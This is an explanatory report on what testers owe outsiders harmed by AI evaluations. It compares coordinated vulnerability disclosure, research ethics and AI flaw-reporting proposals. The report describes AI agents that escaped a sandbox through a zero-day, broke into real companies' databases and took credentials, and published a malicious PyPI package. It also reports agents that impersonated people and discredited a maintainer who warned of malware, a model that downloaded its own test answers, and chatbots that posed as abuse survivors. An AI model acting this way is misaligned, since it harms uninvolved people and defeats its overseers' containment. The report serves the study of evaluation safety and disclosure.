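# Disclosing harm that AI evaluations cause to third parties

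## How a test of an AI system can affect people outside it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The companies that build models, contractors, public institutes and independent research groups all run evaluations before a release. Most affect only the people who run them. In 2026, though, models being tested broke into real companies' systems, published a malicious software package and tried to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code. The people affected had not agreed to take part, and some found out only because the tester contacted them.

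At the end of 2026, there was still no agreement on what testers should disclose, or to whom, when a test affects people outside it. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report, and that governments want this to change.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

The best-documented incidents came from tests of hacking skill. The models in these tests work as agents, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes as language models connected to tools, memory and an environment where they can execute commands, so that they can pursue a task over many steps. The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag test, in which the evaluator hides a piece of data (the "flag") on another machine in a simulated network, gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it to break in and fetch the data. *Investigating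 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that the exercise prescribes no method. The evaluator wants to see which routes the model can find, so nobody knows beforehand everything it will try.

A model sold to the public has several layers of protection. Its training leads it to refuse some requests, classifiers (separate filters) detect and block dangerous activity, and the developer monitors use. Evaluators remove or weaken some of these protections, because if a filter stops an attack early, they can't tell whether the model could have completed the later steps. How much they remove varies. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, ran its models with weakened refusals and no production classifiers. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers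 or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training.

Anthropic concedes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In July it also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the incidents. In a September follow-up, it said only that those safeguards were a layer of defence that the incidents had lacked.

Internet access is a separate decision. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests are supposed to run without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a capable human attacker would have the internet, so a model without it may look weaker than it is. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement by Irregular, a company that several developers hire to test their models, makes the same argument. Irregular had a commercial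 interest in the argument and was responding to a failure of its own, but AISI had no product to defend. AISI has not abandoned the argument, but it now requires teams to justify internet access each time. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume under tighter controls.

### One test run, from the instruction to the log

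A run starts with a written instruction that describes a scenario, such as one in which the agent is a disgruntled employee of a made-up company. The instruction may also list which network addresses belong to the exercise. The evaluator then starts the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The agent issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Software records all of it in a transcript, and at the end a program checks whether the agent found the flag. Irregular describes a typical job as at least thousands of such simulations across several models, with results due in 48 to 72 hours.

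A misconfigured sandbox may have a live internet connection, as happened in Anthropic's tests, where the models were told in their instructions that they were offline. An agent that gets stuck and looks for another way to complete its task will then find real machines. It has little to distinguish them from simulated ones, because evaluators deliberately make simulated networks realistic.

A test's fictional target can also turn out to match a real one. Irregular checks its invented company names against real ones, but it missed a little-known web domain, and models from several developers targeted the real site. Checking only at the design stage would not be enough, because someone may register an unused domain later.

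Agents also use public services as tools. They download software from registries such as PyPI, the public library of packages for the Python programming language, and can upload to them too. One Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, believing that a simulated company would install it. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. OpenAI's models used text-sharing sites and services that take screenshots of web pages. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that routed requests through a website that scans links for threats, to get around limits on their access. When ordinary retrieval failed, some of them also tried to hack three public data providers. Those agents' task was to look up statistics and didn't involve hacking, and they were probably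 being trained rather than tested.

An agent that can open an account or send an e-mail can also contact people directly. AISI's agents wrote to real programmers under invented names. This can also happen in tests that aren't about hacking. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October 2026, agents in another firm's alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends) probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data.

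The transcript records all of this but may go unread. Monitoring software looks for signs of an attack, and a hacking test's transcript is full of them, so real harm is hard to pick out. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run. Finding them afterwards requires a look-back review, which is a search of past test records for harm that nobody noticed at the time. The review can also find near misses, which are actions that could have harmed an outsider but did not.

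### Breaking out, and using an open door

These events differ, though news coverage tends to call them all escapes. OpenAI's models did escape. They had no direct internet access and got it by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. AISI's agents stayed inside their sandbox and misused a connection that the institute had given them. Their instructions named the networks they could attack, but, as OpenAI (2026) noted in an August statement on tests by outside partners, nobody had told them what they could do on the open internet. Anthropic's case falls between the two, because a connection had been left open by mistake. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's models had "found a way to exit an isolated sandbox", which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's account.

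ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* compares the cases and warns against treating them as repeats of the same escape. In a milder case it covers, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, downloaded the answers to its own test from GitHub, a code-sharing site the evaluator had let it access for software maintenance. This spoiled the test result, but the model did not break into anyone's systems.

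Who needs to be told depends on whether the agent broke out or the evaluator gave it access. A breakout exposes a flaw in somebody's software, so the software's maker has to know. Security researchers have an established routine for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline. If the evaluator granted the access, there may be no flaw to fix, and the evaluator needs to explain its own decision. The distinction makes no practical difference to a company whose passwords the agent took. AISI (2026) drew a similar conclusion for its own designs in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether models "behave as expected".

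### The parties and the harm

The developer builds the model, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator may be the developer itself, a contractor such as Irregular, a public institute or an independent group. A platform is a shared service, such as GitHub or PyPI, through which the test reaches outsiders. The affected party is any person or organisation outside the test whose systems, data, time or trust it affects. The authorities are regulators, police and national cybersecurity agencies. The public includes other evaluators who may have made the same mistake in their own set-up.

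One organisation can have two of these roles. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a platform and was also the victim. Each party also knows different things. A contractor may hold the transcripts while the developer understands the model, and the affected party has only its own server logs and no reason to open them. Organisations therefore learn of an incident at different times. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July, and AISI told OpenAI about a different one on 3 August, six days after discovering it. Siddik recommends deciding before a run who will stop it, who will escalate and who will notify. ComplexDiscovery points out that the contracts behind the 2026 tests are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had made these decisions beforehand.

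Exposed data is the most familiar harm. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the model obtained passwords and similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's live data. Even when nothing leaks, the victim has to spend time or money working out what happened and repairing it. SiliconANGLE reports that when a moderator of a wiki called DSeWiki began deleting pages that AI agents had filled with messages to one another, the agents made backup copies. Those agents belonged to OpenAI and were apparently being trained rather than tested, but the moderator would have had the same work to do in either case.

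Deception can harm people without affecting their computers. In the AISI case, SC Media reported that an outsider warned a project's maintainer that a proposed change contained malware, and the agent used a second fake account to discredit him. AISI says it found no resulting real-world harm. That is fair if harm means stolen data or infected machines, but harder to accept if it also includes the effects on the outsider's time and reputation.

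AI agents can harm a shared platform as a whole. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records for OpenAI's agents and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its data services (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, says his best guess is that most of this, too, came from training.

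Finally, the harm from a test can grow after the test has stopped, until somebody removes what the agents left behind. In AISI's test, one agent left a GitHub access token, which works like a password, where anyone could read it. An agent running on a different company's model found the token and used it, and a criminal could have done the same.

### Notification, reporting and public disclosure

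People use "disclosure" for three different acts. Notification means privately telling an affected party, a developer or a platform what happened. A useful notice includes indicators, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file names, that the recipient can use to check its own systems. Reporting means telling a public authority, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Public disclosure means publishing an account that anyone can read.

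AISI briefed authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day of discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users whom the agent had contacted, and then made the incident public. Others took one of these steps without the next. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular told four developers about the problem in its tests in late July, while the public learned of it piecemeal until mid-September.

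Legal duties to report exist but have gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that European law required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for the next incident. None of the three kinds of disclosure can replace the others. A blog post that leaves out the victims' names does not warn them, and a confidential report to a regulator does not help another evaluator with the same faulty sandbox.

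### An invented example: the bicycle shop

In an invented example, a bicycle shop with six employees keeps an online database of 2,300 customers, with their names, addresses and passwords. On 3 March a contractor tests a developer's new model in a sandbox that has an internet connection by mistake. The agent reaches the shop's website, gets in with a weak password and reads the customer table. The flag it was meant to find is not there, so it moves on and eventually fails the test. Nobody reads the transcript until 24 March, when an engineer finds it while searching old runs.

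The shop has noticed nothing, since a login with the right password looks like the owner's. Its customers, some of whom use the same password for their e-mail, do not know that they should change it. The contractor has their addresses, because the table is now in its transcript. But a warning from a testing company they have never heard of would look like a fraud, and sending it would mean using their data a second time. They would believe a warning from the shop, but the shop cannot send one until somebody tells it what happened. The shop's weak password still works for anyone else who tries it.

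The contractor needs to tell the shop what the agent read, and the shop could reasonably ask for help with the repair. The contractor also needs to tell the developer, as well as its other clients if they used the same sandbox. It is less obvious whether the contractor should tell a regulator or the public when the victim is one small shop.

It is also debatable how soon the engineer should tell the database's owner. On 24 March the engineer has only a suspicion, and confirming which rows the agent read may take another week. Calling that day might alarm the owner over nothing, but waiting would leave the database exposed for longer, after three weeks in which nobody looked.

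The contractor must also decide how much detail to give. The shop needs the times, the account the agent used, the addresses the traffic came from and the list of customers. If the contractor published all that, it would expose the customers again and draw attention to a shop with a guessable password. If it published only that "a third party" had experienced "limited access", no outsider could check the claim, and other evaluators would not know what to search for in their own transcripts.

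## Rules taken from security research and research ethics, before 2025

Before 2025 nobody had written a rule for the contractor in the bicycle-shop example. The closest precedents came from two older fields, security research and research ethics. Security researchers had argued for decades about how to tell a software company about a flaw without helping attackers, and universities had rules on what researchers owe to people put at risk by a study.

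### From discovery to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins when somebody outside a software company finds a flaw in its product. The finder sends the company a private report, detailed enough for its engineers to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and writes a fix for users to install. The finder publishes the details after a set period, usually counted from the day of the report. Ideally, most users have installed the fix by then.

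If the company doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they take the case, they try to reach the company and start planning publication. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the published notice credits the finder unless the finder objects. The finder can also publish alone. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists this as an option and says that hard-to-reach companies "often become less so" after a flaw or two has come out without them.

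### Deadlines, and why they are getting shorter

CERT/CC announced a 45-day deadline in October 2000. Government Technology reported that the centre would in most cases publish whether or not a patch existed. The deadline is still 45 days. CERT/CC may extend it when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, or shorten it for an especially serious threat.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave companies twice as long. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company had 90 days to produce a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this on 13 November with a single period that starts on the day of the report and applies whether or not there is a patch. The period is 90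 days now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. If a company patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77 under the old policy, and would publish them on day 90 now. Under the 30-day period, it would publish them on day 30, 17 days before the patch.

Silvanovich's reason is that language models have made attackers faster. An attacker can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost at once, so the 30 days allowed for installing the patch no longer keep the flaw secret. Two parties are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it cannot negotiate over each of them. The team phased in the cut because software companies warned that a sudden one would expose users while the companies were still adapting, and that some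 companies might stop trying to meet the deadline.

Anthropic has made a similar change for flaws it reports to others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. This applies to reports made from January 2027. The policy allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

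CERT/CC disagrees with deadlines shorter than 45 days and doubts they would help. Its policy calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization." CERT/CC is considering how fast a company can fix a flaw, while Google and Anthropic are considering how fast an attacker can exploit one. Both may be right, in which case some flaws will become public before anyone could have fixed them.

All of these policies allow for faster disclosure once attackers are using a flaw. Google then allows seven days, reasoning that more devices are compromised each day the flaw stays undisclosed. It concedes that a week may be too short to produce a patch, but argues that it is enough time to publish advice, such as temporarily switching off a service. Project Zero's new policy keeps this exception, and Anthropic also uses seven days. CERT/CC gives no specific deadline for these cases, but says evidence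 of exploitation will probably shorten its schedule.

### The argument for publishing at once

Some researchers have opposed keeping a flaw private for any period and favored full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the practice "a damned good idea" in a 2007 essay. A company that knows a flaw is secret can put off the repair, since its customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. Attackers may already have found the flaw, in which case secrecy only keeps users from learning about it. Users who know about a flaw can at least disconnect the product.

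The objection to publication is that it also informs attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves, while users have no patch to install. Since 2000, CERT/CC has tried to limit that risk by describing flaws without releasing exploits, which are working examples of an attack. It is just as wary of permanent silence because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public to force a company to act. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presents the coordinated process as a compromise between two extremes, neither of which earlier research had found to be best for society.

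### What happened to fixes and attacks

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their collaborators, mostly economists and information-systems scholars, did much of that research. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), which Arora and Telang wrote with Xu, gives a theoretical argument for deadlines. In its model, a software company chooses when to release a patch, and a planner acting for society chooses how long the flaw stays secret. The company bears only part of the losses from attacks on its customers, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can get the company to patch sooner by shortening the secret period.

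Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether companies respond this way. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports, and compared how long companies took to patch flaws before and after publication. Disclosure made an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched at any given moment. For example, if a secret flaw had a 1 per cent chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days. Raising the chance to 2.5 per cent would cut the average to 40 days.

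That is a large effect, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, and the software industry has changed since. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (The Shape of Code, 2016) reanalysed data shared by the researchers, covering 2001 to 2003.

Google's own early figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Google (2015) reported that companies had fixed 85 per cent of 154 flaws within 90 days of Project Zero reporting them. For the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since October 2014, the figure was 95 per cent. Both figures exclude unfixed flaws, so a company that never fixed anything would not lower them. There was also no comparison group without a deadline.

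It is harder to say whether disclosure increases attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that attract and record attacks, to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. A patch reduced attacks on a flaw that was already public, but when the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually fell. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and dropped quickly afterwards.

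This evidence gives each side some support. The slow rise in attacks on secret flaws suggests that some attackers already knew about them, and the jump after a surprise patch suggests that others learned from the announcement. A patch is itself a kind of disclosure, and Silvanovich made the same point about language models twenty years later.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws released through limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier first attacks, spread attacks faster and exposed more of the possible targets. According to a class summary at Temple University, the total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and over a shorter period. This may be tolerable for a company that patches within days, but a small shop that updates its software twice a year would be worse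 off.

None of these studies measured what happens when an evaluator publishes an account of harm it caused. They are relevant to only one part of such an account, the technical detail that would let someone repeat the intrusion. They give no reason to withhold the fact that the intrusion happened.

### What researchers owe to people outside the study

Unlike the rules security researchers wrote for people who find faults, research ethics starts from the possibility that researchers themselves cause harm. The main American document on research ethics in computing is *The Menlo Report*, which Dittrich and Kenneally wrote for the Department of Homeland Security in 2012. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

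The first is respect for persons, which normally means informed consent. The report extends it to people whom the research affects but does not target, because an experiment on a network easily reaches strangers. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh likely harms against likely benefits beforehand and to plan how they will limit any harm that occurs despite their precautions. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gains. Under the added principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the relevant law, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for what they did.

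An evaluator that followed all this would have a plan for the bicycle shop before the first run. But the report is guidance, and it sets no deadline for telling anyone.

The Common Rule, the US federal policy for research on people that government agencies conduct or fund, requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". Under 2007 guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections, a problem counts if it is unexpected, is at least possibly related to the research, and suggests that the research puts people at greater risk than anyone had recognised. It can count before anyone has been hurt. One of the office's examples is the theft from a car of a researcher's unencrypted laptop holding data on subjects' drug use. The investigator should tell the ethics board within a week if the problem is a serious adverse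 event, such as a death or a stay in hospital, and within two weeks otherwise. The institution and the funding agency should be told within a month after that.

The duty arises only in studies that have human subjects, and a test of a hacking agent studies a model. This limits the words "or others", which would otherwise seem to cover the owner of the bicycle shop. A company that pays for its own tests is also usually outside the policy. Where the duty does apply, it requires a report to a board and an agency, and whether the affected person is told depends on what they decide to do next.

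### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

One well-known case shows how an ethics board can miss this kind of harm. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches under invented names to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches appeared to repair small bugs, but the researchers had designed some of them to introduce a vulnerability, to see whether the volunteers and professionals who review kernel code would notice. AISI's agents approached programmers in much the same way six years later, though the Minnesota researchers did it on purpose.

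No one in the kernel project had agreed to take part. The researchers later explained that if they had asked for permission, reviewers would have been watching for the bad patches. By their account, they e-mailed a reviewer as soon as the reviewer approved a patch, and supplied a correct one instead. The wider kernel community learned of the study in November 2020, when word of the forthcoming paper got out and other researchers objected. The university's ethics board exempted the work because it judged that it was not research on human subjects. The researchers said they were studying the process for accepting patches, though that process consisted of people reading e-mail.

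The dispute resumed in April 2021, when a doctoral student in the same group submitted more poor-quality patches. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool and were unrelated to the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, did not believe this. He wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", announced that he would refuse contributions from the university, and proposed to remove 190 earlier ones. The department suspended the line of research the same day, 21 April. The researchers apologised on 24 April, and on 26 April they withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

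Kernel developers then rechecked 435 contributions from the university. They reported on 5 May that the great majority were sound and that 39 needed repair. None of the deliberately faulty patches had entered the kernel, so the experiment did almost no damage to the code. Most of the harm was the time people spent checking honest work because they no longer trusted the university's account of which patches belonged to the experiment. The researchers might have spared them much of that work by sending the project a complete list when the experiment ended in August 2020.

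### When the finder is also the cause

Coordinated disclosure works partly because the person who finds a flaw is not the one with reasons to hide it. The finder earns credit and sometimes money by disclosing the flaw, while the company would often prefer silence, and a deadline lets the finder put pressure on the company. An evaluator whose agent has broken into a shop both holds the transcript and has reasons to hide it, since disclosure could bring legal claims, lost clients and awkward questions about its sandbox. The evaluator can set itself a deadline, but nobody else will notice if it misses it.

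Nobody else will independently discover a break-in whose only clear trace is a line in a contractor's log. By contrast, when someone finds a software flaw, somebody else will probably find it soon too, which is why Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines. The software company is also under pressure because it knows that an outsider may expose the flaw at any time.

A software company gets 90 days because its engineers need time to write and test a patch, but the shop's customers only need to change their passwords. That takes minutes, and they can't do it until someone tells them. An evaluator may need a few days to confirm what its agent read, and it may hold back publication until the shop has changed its own password. Neither is a reason to wait three months before telling the shop.

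The seven-day rule for flaws under attack is a closer match. Google argued for it on the grounds that the number of victims grows every day. That argument applies directly when an agent has left something harmful behind, such as the package on PyPI. It applies less well after the agent has stopped and someone has cleaned up, though the shop's weak password remains a risk.

The ordinary 90-day disclosure procedure still suits any software flaw that a model's escape exposes. For example, after OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, there were flaws to report to the software maker JFrog.

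Another practice from security research transfers more easily. Since July 2025, Project Zero has been trying out an early public notice (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the company, the product and the dates but withholds the technical details. Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the idea in his blog post *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). An evaluator could similarly announce that an incident had occurred and when a full account would follow, but it would have to leave out the name of the company affected.

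### Safe harbours and forms for reporting AI flaws

From 2024 a group of AI researchers tried to adapt the security rules to AI, out of concern for outsiders who get into trouble for testing models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers' terms of service forbade much useful testing and that several companies had suspended researchers' accounts. It asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts and let them appeal if the company suspended one by mistake.

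In return, researchers would agree to test only authorized systems, avoid disrupting services or violating privacy, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data.

The last duty comes nearest to covering harm that an evaluator causes, but it is designed for a different situation. The report goes to the company whose system the researcher was testing, which usually also holds the exposed data and can warn its own customers. In the bicycle-shop example, the report would go to the developer and not to the shop. Deleting every copy protects the customers, but if the contractor did it too early, it would also destroy the list of whom to warn and the evidence of what the agent had done.

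The protection also depends on following the rules, and an evaluator whose agent has broken into a stranger's database has gone outside the permitted systems. Admitting what happened may therefore cause the evaluator to lose its protection, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Even a generous developer could promise only that it would not sue the researcher itself. Under the proposal, it would also tell others that the researcher had acted in good faith, but it could not waive the shop's claims or, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged, remove criminal liability.

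The proposal was written for another purpose, so none of this is a fault in it. In 2024 its authors pictured the typical evaluator as an academic whose account a large company could close. In most of the 2026 incidents, the evaluator was the large company, its paid contractor or a government institute, and the third party needed protection. Legislators had not filled the gap in protection for outside researchers either. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, found in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that none of ten US state bills contained a safe harbour for research done with AI help.

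Other work focused on how to report a flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that the security process was too narrow because many AI failures, such as biased results, are not security holes. They proposed an independent panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group returned to the same problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard report form, safe harbours and a centre that would pass reports to every developer whose models might share the flaw, according to Stanford HAI's article *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Longpre said that people at the time either e-mailed a developer and heard nothing more or complained on social media. The group's guidelines included a rule that researchers should do no harm to users, but the Stanford article describes no procedure for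 a researcher who has already caused harm.

The form became a working tool in 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The new form starts with a question about whether the flaw has "already caused an incident of harm" to people, rights, property or infrastructure, so an evaluator could use it to report its own accident. The other two opening questions are about malicious use and child sexual abuse material, and neither covers whether the person filling in the form caused the harm.

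The tool can address one report to many recipients, but at its launch in July only a few organisations were receiving reports through it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Longpre and colleagues hope that standard reports will get timely warnings to affected parties. However, the recipients they list are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases, so the evaluator would still have to contact the bicycle shop directly.

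## The first AI tests on people who had not agreed, 2025 to June 2026

Two tests in 2025 reached strangers without their consent, and neither involved hacking. In the first, researchers who had planned their work at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments to a debate forum. In the second, a small non-profit gave AI agents e-mail accounts and open-ended goals, and the agents sent hundreds of e-mails to people outside the project.

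### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a forum with about 3.8 million users on the discussion site Reddit. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's mind, the user awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of which arguments worked.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the test, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system wrote 16 candidate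 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

The accounts did not reveal that an AI was writing. One posed as a survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 43 per cent of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. The users had not given informed consent, but the researchers told the profiling model that they had, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

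Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Human replies earned one 3 per cent of the time. The profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the study, added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If users who disliked the replies deleted their posts more often, the success rates would be too high.

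### Forty days from the notice to the announcement

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment after that, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet the researchers cited the committee's approval when they wrote to the forum.

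The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and called the message a "disclosure step" in the approved study. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments and apologised. They also supplied their draft and a list of accounts, some of which Reddit had already removed for breaking its terms. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reported that the researchers wanted to "debrief" the forum, meaning to tell its members what had happened, and that the moderators' anger surprised them. The moderators asked the researchers to issue an apology and not to publish the study, but they refused.

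The moderators then complained to the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the committee had handled the study, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum. They also said that the approved plan was to use arguments that appealed to people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The committee's chair replied that the committee had investigated, had formally warned the principal investigator and would coordinate with communities before such studies. The committee had no power to stop publication, and it thought suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks "minimal".

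The CMV Mod Team (2025) told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April, in *META*. The moderators explained that they had waited to give the university time to answer, so part of the 40-day delay was their own choice. They listed 13 accounts that were still active. They also locked the AI comments but left them up so that people could read them in context.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within about a week the researchers gave up on publishing, and they later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". The moderators had kept the researchers' names private, but one researcher told another Zurich scholar that the group was receiving dozens of death threats.

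### The AI Village e-mails

AI Village is an experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. Since April 2025 it has given several AI models computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and let anyone watch. The first goal was to raise money for charity. On 21 November 2025, AI Village published *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which reported that four Claude models had sent about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the e-mails contained errors, invented claims or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which must have limited the damage.

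The organisers left the e-mail accounts on and set the goal "Do random acts of kindness" for Christmas Day. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 sent a long thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, having already written to the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum that morning. The e-mail to Pike included a notice that the sender was an AI system and that its conversations went online by default. Pike posted that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the project's public logs. He noted that some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the agent had signed with the model's name.

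Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited e-mails. He conceded that the team probably should have done so when the agents first started writing to organisations. Willison at first thought this too weak and wanted their e-mail accounts disabled. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere, so the organisers would need the instruction anyway.

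The organisers later wrote, in a summary quoted by the Linux site It's FOSS, that the agents had taken the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After van Rossum and another developer, Dan Abramov, complained, the agents began building a prototype that would let people opt in. The organisers kept the agents in contact with the outside world, and in March 2026 set them a new goal of interacting with AI agents elsewhere. AI Digest (2026), the project's website, reported that the agents were by then established on at least eight outside platforms.

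### Would consent have spoiled the measurement?

The Zurich researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary", since a real manipulator would not announce itself. Ethics boards sometimes accept this argument. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the American conditions for waiving consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research must be impracticable without it. Where appropriate, people must also receive information afterwards.

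"Minimal" usually means no worse than what people would encounter anyway. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, which reports a Twitter experiment, defends its waiver partly by arguing that Twitter users are often misinformed about who runs an account. By that reasoning, researchers may add more deception to platforms that are already more deceptive. The argument is a poor fit for r/changemyview, whose rules banned undisclosed AI to keep out that kind of deception.

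The claim that the research could not practicably have been done with consent is also doubtful, because people can agree to a study without knowing everything about it. Every participant in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent, but nobody knew whether the other party was a person or an AI. A research board at the UK AI Security Institute approved that study. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) agreed to take part, talked to a model with a hidden incentive, and learned about the incentive at the end.

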